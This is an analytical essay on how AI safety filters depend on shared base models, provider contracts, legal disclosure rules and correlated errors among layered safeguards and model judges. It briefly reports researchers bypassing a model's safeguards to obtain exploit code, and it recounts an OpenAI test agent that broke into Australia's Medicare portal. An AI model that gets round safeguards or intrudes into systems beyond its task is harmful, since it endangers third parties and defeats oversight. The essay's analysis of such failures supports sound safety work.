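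Entries also go out of date. Suppose an entry contains n facts that change independently, each at an average rate of r times a year. The probability that all of them are still correct after t years is

p = e^(−n × r × t).

If six facts each change about once every two years, p is 78% after a month and 5% after a year. A register updated only once a year would therefore be nearly useless for finding a shared host during an outage. DORA requires firms to keep their registers current, although supervisors collect them only once a year. For AI systems, software could update the model version, hash and host each time the operator installs a new release. Staff would still have to update replacement times and run failover tests.

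Vendors may object that their choice of base model is a trade secret. If they sent a hash instead of the name, anyone could identify the model by computing the hashes of popular open-weight models and looking for a match. A trusted registrar could combine each name with a secret key and give customers the resulting code, which outsiders could not reverse. But the clinic knows the base model of its own assistant, so any check that shows the filter shares that model also reveals the vendor's secret. In that case, the vendor has to choose between secrecy and the customer's safety. A confidentiality agreement, or disclosure to a regulator alone, would limit who else finds out.

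The hardest objection to a central register is that it would help attackers. Anyone who stole a complete register could search it for filters that fail open and depend on a single login service, then attack that service. Attackers can already learn some of this from download counts and public documentation, but they cannot easily learn which applications fail open.

Regulators can reduce the damage from a stolen register by collecting less. To count how many operators share a component, they need only the names of the components and their links. The operator can keep the entries on failure behaviour and tests, and show them to an inspector on request. A thief would still learn which components are most widely shared, and so most worth attacking. A central register has to hold that information because the regulator collects it for that purpose. The EU publishes the names of the suppliers it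 designates but not the registers behind them, and a register of AI safety measures would need at least that much secrecy.

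## Contracts and the power to withdraw access

From a complete register, the clinic could learn which companies its filter relies on, but not whether one of them could withdraw its service tomorrow. That depends on the companies' contracts. Small customers rarely negotiate these and instead click to accept a provider's standard terms, often before anyone has thought of building a safety measure on the service.

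### What the standard terms allow

Suppose the filter's vendor runs its classifier on a model from OpenAI. Under the standard business agreement that OpenAI published in May 2025, the company can suspend a customer if the law requires it, if the customer breaks the agreement or OpenAI's policies, or to deal with a security emergency. It promises reasonable efforts to warn the customer first, but "may do so without prior notice" where reasonably necessary. The vendor might therefore learn of a suspension from its own error messages. (A revised agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms, so some clauses may have changed.)

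Ending the contract usually takes longer. OpenAI can terminate if the customer fails to fix a serious breach within 30 days of a written warning. Anthropic can end a contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason, or immediately if it believes the law forbids the service, according to ConductAtlas's summary. Anthropic's terms of June 2025, quoted by ConductAtlas, also allow a suspension if "any vendor suspends or terminates Anthropic's use of any third-party services" that customers need for access. Anthropic accepts no liability for the consequences. A dispute between Anthropic and a cloud company could therefore stop a filter even if the filter's vendor had done nothing wrong.

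Customers have less protection when a model is changed than when it is withdrawn. OpenAI's agreement requires notice of an update only if it "materially reduces the Services functionality". The customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave, and must give 30 days' notice if it does. If an update caused overdose questions to score below the vendor's threshold, OpenAI could fairly argue that it had not reduced functionality, since the classifier still returned scores and might be more accurate overall.

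A vendor can avoid some surprises by using a dated version of a model, but providers retire those too. Anthropic has promised at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, which is enough time for a vendor that starts promptly to choose a new threshold and repeat the tests. Amazon Web Services has promised its customers a year's notice before it drops a major function they use, with exceptions for emergencies and legal requirements.

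If a service is down for longer than the contract allows, the usual remedy is a credit against the bill. Suppose the vendor pays $400 a month to host the filter, and the contract gives a 10% credit for a month with too much downtime. The vendor gets $40, whether the clinic's application failed closed or sent patients unfiltered answers. If the filter stays up but approves every message, the vendor gets no credit, because the host counts the filter as available.

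OpenAI's total liability to a customer is normally capped at what the customer paid it over the previous 12 months, with exceptions such as gross negligence. If a vendor pays OpenAI $60,000 a year and a faulty update harms all 500 of the vendor's customers, the cap works out at $120 per customer. OpenAI has offered its moderation service free of charge, so its liability to a vendor that used nothing else would be capped at zero.

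Restrictions on use can also affect customers who mean no harm. OpenAI forbids customers to bypass "any protective measures or safety mitigations". A clinic that sends 200 dangerous questions a day to test whether its assistant still refuses them could appear to be looking for a way around the refusals. Getting the provider's written permission first would be sensible.

Subcontractors matter because they may handle patients' messages or run their own checks. According to OpenAI's list of subcontractors, for example, companies hosting web pages made with ChatGPT may run safety classifiers on them and share the results. Under OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum*, a customer can object to a new subcontractor that will process personal data. If the customer and OpenAI have not settled the objection within 30 days, either may end the affected service. A vendor that maintains its objection could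 therefore lose the service its filter runs on.

The agreement offers the customer little help when it ends. The customer's rights "will cease immediately", and OpenAI deletes the customer's content within 30 days unless the law or another agreement requires otherwise. The vendor should already have its own copies of its test questions, results and thresholds, because it will need them to check a replacement.

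### Ninety days' notice that shrinks to ten

The clinic has no contract with most of these companies. It has one with the software firm, which bought the filter from the vendor. Suppose the firm promises the clinic 90 days' notice before the filter ends, while the vendor has promised the firm only 14. If the vendor gives its 14 days and the firm takes four days to pass the news on, the clinic gets

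14 − 4 = 10 days.

The firm has broken its promise, and the clinic may be able to claim compensation, up to any cap the firm set in its contract. But compensation would not restore the message filter. To keep its promise, the firm would have needed another way to run a filter for the remaining weeks.

Suppose also that the clinic needs three weeks to choose and test a replacement, and starts when it hears the news.

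| Vendor's notice to the firm | Firm's promise to the clinic | Notice the clinic can count on | Time without a tested filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 90 days | 86 days | None |
| 90 days | 14 days | 14 days | 7 days |
| 14 days | 90 days | 10 days | 11 days |
| None (immediate suspension) | 90 days | None | 21 days |

In the second row, the firm may have had notice for 76 days before it has to tell the clinic. The clinic can fix this by requiring in its own contract that the firm pass on any notice within, for example, two working days. That would not fix the problem in the third row, so the clinic should ask to see the notice period in the vendor's contract before it relies on the firm's promise. The problem in the last row is the hardest to avoid, because both OpenAI and Anthropic can suspend customers immediately in some circumstances. The clinic therefore needs a rule for what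 happens when the filter stops without warning, however long the notice periods are further down the chain.

Audit rights weaken in a similar way. Once a year, OpenAI will give a customer such as the vendor a copy of its latest independent audit of security controls. The report is confidential. The vendor may share it with its own staff, contractors and agents, but needs permission to share it with the clinic. Even if the clinic saw the report, it would not learn how many overdose questions the filter misses, because the audit covers only OpenAI's security.

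Bargaining power affects who can get better terms. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025) uses a health-care supply chain to illustrate how a participant's position and power shape the remedies available to it after a harm. A clinic with one chatbot is in a weak position to negotiate. Large partners can get individual contracts, but these have not always protected them from losing access.

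### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for selected organisations to use in defending computer systems. Three days later the US government applied export controls to both. In its first statement, Anthropic said that the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, barred access by any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, and gave no specific details of the security concern (quoted in Willison, 2026).

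Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, including the US citizens the order did not cover. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. European customers were not exempt, even though their contracts under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are with its Irish company.

According to Anthropic, the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Their method made the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models, including some from other developers, could do the same. It trained a new classifier that blocks the method in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic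 restored Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after the suspension. Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had no fixed date for its return.

The suspension kept anyone from using the bypass until Anthropic had repaired the safeguard. If Anthropic is right about the weaker models, that protected people from very little. Organisations using Mythos 5 to look for weaknesses in their own systems lost access, although the government let some US organisations have it back from 26 June. Any filter or monitor running on Fable 5 would also have stopped, but there were probably few of these, because the model was three days old and Anthropic's other models stayed available. The same order against a model that had been running filters for a year would have done much more damage.

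### The Department of War and Anthropic's safeguards

In March 2026 the US Department of War designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and began phasing its models out of military use. Park and Shih (2026), in *Margin of Safety #48*, attribute these decisions to a disagreement about acceptable uses. Anthropic had declined to change certain safeguards and would not support some military applications, partly because it had not designed or tested its models for them. The department began moving to other suppliers.

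This time the customer withdrew. Anthropic kept its safeguards, but the department would no longer use the models they applied to. Whatever safeguards replaced them depended on the new suppliers' models and terms. A contractual restriction can therefore protect people only while the customer finds the service worth having on those terms, and a customer as large as a defence ministry can usually find another supplier.

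Park and Shih, who work for a venture capital firm that invests in security companies, disagree about who should decide. Shih thinks a provider is right to refuse a dangerous use that nobody has trained or evaluated the model for. Park thinks the user should be mainly responsible if the provider clearly explains the model's limits. Shih's view is more convincing for uses that could injure people outside the contract, since they never agreed to rely on the user's judgement. But it gives the provider a say in decisions that a government would normally regard as its own.

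A customer that switches suppliers also loses evidence about how its model behaves. Park and Shih point out that many customers lack the test data to compare one model with another. A department that had spent a year learning where Claude made mistakes would have to start again with the new model, and would have to retest any monitor it had tuned to those mistakes.

### Cursor's postponed deadline

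SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, completed its $60 billion purchase of the coding tool Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor and proposed a shutoff date of 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says the contract allowed cancellation for a limited time after a change of control. The 76 days' notice was the longest the contract provided for.

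OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It also said it had to make sure that customers used its upcoming model, Astra, properly. It said Cursor would get no future models, though existing ones would stay available during the notice period. After that, developers could still use OpenAI's models in Cursor by supplying their own API keys.

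The cut-off never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended the access without setting a new deadline (Clubic, *OpenAI fait volte-face*). On 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agreement keeps OpenAI's models in the tool, now called Grok Build, and adds Astra. OpenAI says the agreement also contains stronger protections on how customers use its models and their outputs, but has not described those protections.

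If those protections are real, the threat of withdrawal strengthened a safety measure without anyone losing access. Outsiders cannot tell whether they are real, and both sides had commercial motives. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued in September that the decision turned access to models into a means of competition, since OpenAI sells a rival tool, Codex.

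A completed withdrawal could also have removed a check on AI-written code. Some programmers have one developer's model review code written by another's, in the hope that the two make different mistakes. A team that used OpenAI's models in Cursor to review code from Grok would have had to supply its own API key or find another reviewer. With 76 days' notice, it could have tested a replacement before losing access.

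### What the law requires

EU law sets some minimum contract terms, and its rules are most detailed for finance. Article 30 of DORA, the EU regulation behind the registers that banks keep, requires a written contract for every digital service. The contract must describe the service and its expected performance, name the countries where the supplier provides it and processes data, and include termination rights with minimum notice periods. The article does not say how long those periods must be, so a 14-day clause could satisfy its wording, although a supervisor might expect more.

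Contracts for critical or important functions must also include precise performance targets, rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and a transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service while the firm moves elsewhere. They must also set out whether the supplier may subcontract such a function, and on what conditions. OpenAI's standard agreement of 2025 falls short because it offers a yearly audit report instead of an inspection and its termination clause has no transition period. A bank would need extra terms before using it for such a function. But the filter on a bank's chatbot may not count as critical or important, since DORA defines these functions mainly by their effect on the bank's finances, operations and legal compliance. A transition period also would not have kept Fable 5 running against a government order.

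Clinics are outside DORA, but Article 25(4) of the EU's AI Act could apply to them through the software firm if the assistant counts as a high-risk system. A chatbot that sorts emergency patients by urgency probably would, while one that only repeats the clinic's leaflets might not. The article requires the provider of a high-risk system and each company that supplies a component to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Under such an agreement, the software firm could insist on learning which base model the filter uses. The article does not require suppliers to give notice before they withdraw a component.

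The law also exempts suppliers who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. If the filter's vendor built on an open base model, the exemption would not cover that model's developer. A small classifier that only detects dangerous messages would probably qualify, so the firm could use it without a written agreement. The exemption is reasonable for volunteers who publish their work for free, but it also means that the law requires least of suppliers whose free classifiers may be part of thousands of filters.

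These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Until the duties apply, the firm gets only what it can negotiate.

### Cutting off misuse at once

Providers have good reason to want the power to suspend accounts without notice. A thief was testing stolen Amazon credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload of the second of two malicious LiteLLM releases. Fourteen days' notice to the account holder would have left the thief two weeks to use them. Explaining a suspension beforehand can also show an attacker how the provider detected the misuse.

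Customers can answer that suspicions of misuse are often wrong, and that filters are unusually likely to attract them. Because filters screen dangerous messages, a vendor's traffic may consist largely of questions about overdoses, weapons and self-harm. An automated detector could mistake this traffic for serious misuse, and suspending the account could then leave thousands of conversations unfiltered.

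The choice can be put roughly as an inequality. Let p be the probability that the suspected misuse is real, M the harm it would do during a notice period, and L the harm from cutting off the service without warning. An immediate suspension is justified if

p × M > L.

With a stolen key, p is close to 1 and M may be large. L is small if the provider can cancel that key without disabling the customer's other keys. With a change of owner, such as Cursor's, there may be no misuse yet, so M is uncertain, but L is easy to foresee. OpenAI gave Cursor the longest notice available, which suggests that it did not consider the danger immediate.

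For a filter, L can be very large, but the provider rarely knows that an account is running one. A contract could let the vendor register a key as belonging to a safety measure and name someone for the provider to call before any suspension that can wait an hour. The provider could also restrict the key instead of cancelling it. A guard model needs to return only a word such as "safe" or "unsafe", so limiting replies to one word would keep the filter working while making the key nearly useless to someone seeking instructions for a weapon. A patient attacker could still extract information through thousands of yes-or-no questions, so the provider would need to watch for unusual patterns. A vendor could accept the limit and the monitoring more easily than losing its filter without warning.

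## What suppliers and customers tell each other

A provider that suspends a vendor's API keys during an investigation can leave the safety filter's key active only if the vendor has told it which key the filter uses. Most other dependencies also need to be disclosed, because a company will not test or monitor a dependency it doesn't know about, or keep a replacement ready.

Suppose the clinic's vendor tests its filter on questions from a public health forum that the base model's developer had already used for training. The filter may score well because its base model was trained on those questions. Hopkins and colleagues describe such hidden overlaps. A company that doesn't know about the overlap may trust its model too much on the shared data, fail to monitor for problems and have no way to fix them. The vendor could avoid this mistake if the developer told it which websites were in the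 training data.

### Seven handovers

Suppliers should give customers information about the clinic's filter along with the product, and customers should tell suppliers when something goes wrong. Some of this information can be lost each time one company passes it to the next.

| Handover | What the receiver needs to know | What can go missing | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling firm to developer | How workers chose the labels | The doubtful cases | The developer buys finished labels |
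| Developer to filter vendor | Training data, weaknesses, changes | Data sources, failed tests | Trade secrets, fear of lawsuits |
| Vendor to software firm | Base model, test conditions, incidents | The test conditions | The sales material gives one accuracy figure |
| Software firm to clinic | What happens when the filter is down | That the application fails open | The clinic doesn't know to ask |
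| Clinic to software firm | Which message got through | The patient's exact words | Medical confidentiality |
| Software firm to vendor | Which component failed | The cause | The firm cannot see inside the filter |
| Vendor to developer | Failures that many customers share | Most small failures | Reporting costs time and may embarrass the vendor |

If a report has an 80% chance of getting through each of the three upstream handovers, only about half of the clinic's reports reach the developer (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Lost reports matter most for shared defects. If a hundred clinics each see their filter miss one question about an overdose, each may put it down to bad luck, and only the developer could notice that all the filters share a base model.

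Privacy rules can also hide misuse from the developer. OpenAI normally keeps API traffic for up to 30 days to look for abuse, but approved customers can have it store nothing. That protects patient data, for example, but OpenAI then has to rely more on the customer to report misuse.

### An explanation assembled from parts

Some of the information companies pass on is estimated, and combining estimates can multiply their errors. Hopkins and colleagues studied this using a hiring tool. One program reads scanned documents, a second extracts the text, a third predicts how good each candidate is, and the hiring tool recommends whom to hire. Suppose the tool's developer must explain each recommendation. It has little access to the other companies' models, so it asks each company for an explanation and combines the answers with its own.

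Each explanation estimates how much a model's output would change if one feature of the input changed slightly. Producing one can take hundreds or thousands of queries to the model. The last developer in the chain could query all the upstream models itself, but this might raise its API costs by several orders of magnitude.

A simple case in the preprint by Hopkins and colleagues shows how the errors build up. Every model passes its input on unchanged, so a correct explanation gives all features equal weight. Suppose each company's estimate is 10% too high for the same feature and 10% too low for a second one. After five companies, the combined explanation gives the first feature 2.7 times the weight of the second (1.1⁵ / 0.9⁵). Random errors would partly cancel, but the expected distortion would still grow with each company.

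Their theorem covers a single line of d models:

e₁ ≤ C^(d−1) × e_d + K × (1 + C + … + C^(d−2)).

Here e_d is the expected squared error in the explanation of the model furthest upstream, and e₁ is the error at the end of the chain. C and K depend on the models and on how noisy the estimates are. If C is 2 and there are five models, the limit on the final error is 16 times the first error plus 15K. Hopkins and colleagues call this growth exponential, which is true only if C is above 1. If the models dampen changes in their inputs and the estimates are precise, C can be below 1 and early errors fade. The theorem also assumes that errors average out to zero, so it does not cover a supplier that always makes its model look better than it is.

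The researchers then simulated chains of various lengths and widths, using small neural networks and artificial data with 12 features. In each of 50 trials, they explained 100 predictions twice, once with access to the whole chain and once by combining separate explanations. The two versions generally agreed less as the chain got longer and as each model had more suppliers. An applicant who followed the combined explanation would also have needed to change more to reverse a rejection. The paper graphs these results without giving exact values, and the networks were much simpler than commercial models, so the size of the effect in real products is unknown.

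Hopkins and colleagues conclude that companies should be careful with any information they pass along a chain. A plain fact, such as the hash of a base model, can pass through five companies without losing accuracy, but the danger is that one of them will be unwilling to pass it on. A filter's accuracy figure is more like the explanations in the study, because it becomes less reliable each time a company changes the filter or its inputs.

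### Parts that pass their own tests

Correct information about every component may still not show what happens when the components work together. Neumann and Singh use the word "cascade" for the way components change what later components receive and do. They argue that most safety tests examine a base model, a single component or a finished application. Tests of the first two miss effects that appear only in combination. A test of the application may catch a bad answer without showing which combination caused it or who should fix it. Because each company sees only its own parts, often nobody can test the whole chain.

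The clinic's filter could fail if the vendor tested it on complete questions but the software firm, to save money, sends it only the patient's latest message. Suppose a patient asks for the maximum dose of a painkiller and then writes, "What if I took double?" The second message looks harmless by itself, so the filter passes it, and the assistant, which has both messages, answers. The vendor's test was sound and the firm's saving looked reasonable, but the vendor never told the firm that the filter needed the whole question.

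Neumann and Singh's paper is conceptual and contains no experiments, but it cites other researchers' evidence that performance can degrade when small models work in sequence. The open internet connection in Irregular's tests of Anthropic's models is a better practical example. Anthropic's prompts and the test environment contradicted each other, and examining either one alone would not have revealed this.

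Nobody has measured how often such interactions defeat a safety measure, or how many of them an ordinary test of the finished application would catch. Neumann and Singh call unintended failures "inevitable" when no single party can observe how the components interact, a stronger claim than their evidence supports. They propose testing interactions as well as models, and want methods for tracing how each component changes a message. Testing every combination is rarely feasible, since six components with three settings each give 729 combinations (3⁶). The clinic could test the likely ones, such as its usual filter with the gateway's backup model.

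### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Canberra), an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was testing the agent internally, without a public model's usual safeguards, and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released in parliament to reconstruct what followed. The table uses Australian dates.

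| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| Internal record to OpenAI's email | 12 August or earlier to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Email to first reading | 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours |
| First reading to confirmation of the flaw | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |

OpenAI found the break-in while reviewing billions of old test and training runs. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed its delay in telling the government to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI has since said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).

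During those 29 or more days, Services Australia, which was responsible for the portal, had no warning of the flaw. It could not use OpenAI's findings to close the flaw, check whether anyone else had used it, preserve old logs or look for the small test file that the agent had created on the server. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records, but Services Australia could not begin to check that conclusion until it heard of the break-in. An early message with only the portal's name and the type of flaw would have let it start.

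The government's procedures added to the delay. OpenAI wrote to a public inbox for security tips, and staff found the email in a daily sweep. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Even if OpenAI had told the government sooner, about 54 days would have passed before the company noticed anything, and only better monitoring of its own agents could have shortened that period.

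Services Australia was a victim rather than a customer, so a notice clause in a supplier's contract would not have helped. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that notifying victims was at their discretion and that they would welcome a law requiring it, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government plans to introduce such a law in 2027, but the official review behind the plan recommends only that it "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). A parliamentary committee also wants independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Such experts might have shortened the 29 days,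 since by then OpenAI had a record they could have found.

### What EU law makes developers disclose

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to give companies that build on those models enough information to understand what the models can and cannot do. Annex XII lists the minimum information they must provide. A voluntary Code of Practice adds that developers should publish a contact address and normally answer customers' requests for further necessary information within 14 days.

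| What the filter's vendor needs | What the rules provide |
|---|---|
| Intended tasks, permitted uses, technical requirements | Annex XII requires them |
| Training data | Annex XII requires its type and origin; a public summary names the main websites |
| Known weaknesses | Article 53 requires a "good understanding" of limitations |
| Safety test results | Regulators can ask for them; Annex XII does not list them |
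| Warning of a change | Developers must keep the document current, but need not send out each update |
| Notice of an incident | Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to regulators |
| The developer's cloud company and labelling firms | Annex XII does not ask for their names |

The last row shows a serious gap for anyone looking for single points of failure. Article 53 also places no duty on a developer's suppliers, so a labelling firm that finds a mistake in its instructions must tell the developer only if their contract or some other law requires it.

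Developers of many open-weight models do not have to supply Annex XII documents, although they must still publish the summary of training data. This exemption does not cover models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. If the clinic's three models share an ordinary open base model, the vendor may get only the public model card. The clinic has no right to the documents under Article 53 in any case, because it uses a finished system and does not build one.

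The law requires less information to flow upstream, from customers to suppliers. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, a clinic that uses such a system will have to report serious incidents to the system's provider and to the authorities. But neither Article 53 nor this reporting duty requires the provider to pass the report on to the base model's developer.

Public disclosure varies widely. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on 100 kinds of information they could publish. In the December 2025 edition, 13 developers averaged about 40 points, down from 58 in the previous edition. The researchers had changed many criteria and added new companies, so the drop does not prove that the same developers had become more secretive. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least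 about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release. The index counts only public information, so a large customer may learn more in private.

### Warning customers without helping attackers

Disclosure can also help attackers. Neumann and Singh point out that revealing a system prompt written for safety could let people design attacks around it. Issuing the missing warning about the clinic's filter would carry the same risk. If the vendor announced that the filter needs complete questions, the software firm could correct its settings, but anyone else could learn to split a dangerous question in two.

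The vendor could warn its customers first and publish the details after they have had time to act. Software security already works similarly. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the supplier 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it.

Competitors can also exchange warnings in a closed group. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. A filter vendor outside the group would hear of a flaw only if a member passed the warning on.

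US aviation offers another model for reporting failures in the field. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others, removed their names and published the lessons. People who file reports get some protection from penalties, which gives them a reason to report their own mistakes. Through a similar system for AI, developers could learn that many filters miss the same kind of question, without the clinics being named or patients' words being repeated.

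Restricted sharing becomes less reliable as more people receive the secret. If a vendor tells 500 customers and each has a 1% chance of leaking the details, the chance of at least one leak is 99.3% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). The vendor could instead give the details to a regulator and a few testers, and tell customers only what to change, such as "send the filter the whole conversation". An attacker might guess the weakness from that instruction, but customers that followed it promptly would already have fixed it.

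## Second suppliers and other remedies

A clinic that finds it depends heavily on one filter vendor may buy a second filter, which protects it from the first vendor's outages. The second filter may also catch more dangerous messages, depending on how often both filters miss the same ones.

### Three layers that each miss 10%

Suppose the clinic's filter, assistant and monitor each fail on 10% of dangerous questions. If their failures are independent, all three fail on 0.1% of those questions (0.1³). *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which stacking five independent techniques that each fail 1% of the time reduces the risk to one in ten billion.

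Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model to allow for shared causes. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from a cause that disables all of them, and that the rest are independent. If each of n layers fails on a share q of dangerous questions, they all fail together at a rate of about

βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ.

With q at 10% and β at one fifth, three layers have a joint failure rate of 0.02 + 0.08³, or about 2.05%, which is roughly twenty times the 0.1% rate for three independent layers.

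| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Two layers | Three layers | Five layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00% | 0.10% | 0.001% |
| 5% | 1.40% | 0.59% | 0.50% |
| 20% | 2.64% | 2.05% | 2.00% |
| 50% | 5.25% | 5.01% | 5.00% |

The term βq does not shrink as the number of layers n grows, so extra layers soon stop helping. With three layers and β = 20%, adding two more layers lowers the rate from 2.05% to 2.00%, whereas halving β lowers it to 1.07%.

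β is hard to estimate because, as *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) notes, engineers usually have plenty of data on single failures and very little on joint ones. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), on digital controls in nuclear plants, describes methods that derive β by scoring features of the design. It also distinguishes the cause of a failure from the coupling factor that lets the cause reach several components. In the clinic's case, the cause is a defect in the base model, and the coupling factor is all three systems' use of that model. The clinic cannot repair the defect, but it can choose a filter with a different base model. *Modelling common cause failures of large digital I&C systems* (2014) notes that diversity reduces common-cause failures but never eliminates them.

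Adding layers also cannot make the software that combines their results more reliable. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies the beta-factor model to three language-model agents that vote, and identifies the voting rule as a single point of failure. The system fails at least as often as the rule does, however many agents vote. In the clinic, the equivalent is the application code that reads the filter's result and decides where to send the message.

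### How independent different models are

Most of the evidence comes from models answering test questions, and little of it directly concerns safety measures. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) notes that security researchers routinely recommend layering but had never measured whether two safeguards fail on different inputs.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers on two public leaderboards. On one, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

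On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement by about seven percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about eight, so most of the excess agreement was also present between models with no known connection. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for shared developers and architectures. In one extreme case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time when both erred, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. A clinic that bought both for diversity might in effect be relying on a single model.

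Kim and colleagues' percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't estimate β. A filter that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" can miss a dangerous message only by labeling it "safe", so the clinic needs to know how often two filters are wrong at the same time.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built on a measure that allows for chance:

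κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If they are both right or both wrong on 91%, κ is 0.5. The researchers' version of κ also accounts for how confident the models are and which wrong answer they choose. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same band. Similarity rose with accuracy, so upgrading an assistant and its filter to better models could make their mistakes more alike. Like Kim and colleagues, they relied mainly on multiple-choice questions, and they did not establish why the mistakes converge.

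Newer papers express the overlap as a number of independent votes. If N models' errors have an average correlation ρ, their votes are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones, according to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026). In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models judging which of two answers was better had a correlation of 0.206, so they were worth about 3.5 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, 5.1% of the total, where independence would predict fewer than one. Each judge seems to have erred on roughly a third of the questions, so by this crude comparison about 15% of a judge's errors were common to the whole panel. A β of a fifth is therefore a reasonable guess, although none of these tasks involved spotting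 dangerous messages.

The errors of commercial models from competing developers can overlap even more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical correlation between people's errors.

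The benefit of using a different model family is less clear. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough numerical estimates. Their average errors correlated at 0.83, or about 0.65 when extreme questions counted for less, and models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than models from different families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found a clear family effect in one dataset, but changing the family, the prompt or the training seed never eliminated the shared errors. A filter from another family therefore protects the clinic from a backdoor or defect specific to one set of weights, but protects it much less from mistakes that most models make.

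The clinic can get more out of several filters by choosing the right rule for combining them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when 15 models answered questions on Colombian law, a majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, worse than the best single model at 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. In an exam, nobody knows in advance which model to believe. The clinic doesn't need to know which filter is right, because it can send a message to a nurse whenever any filter flags it. This rule causes more false alarms. If three filters each flag 5% of harmless messages independently, nurses receive about 14% of those messages (1 − 0.95³).

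### When the judge shares a base with the model

Mistakes that a monitor shares with the model it checks are especially damaging. Kim and colleagues had models mark other models' answers and found that a model acting as judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. Judges overrated models weaker than themselves, particularly those from their own developer.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, though the small Qwen model had scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model 51%. The marks a model received correlated with its similarity to the judge, at 0.84 on average across the judges. Controlling for the models' accuracy reduced the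 correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

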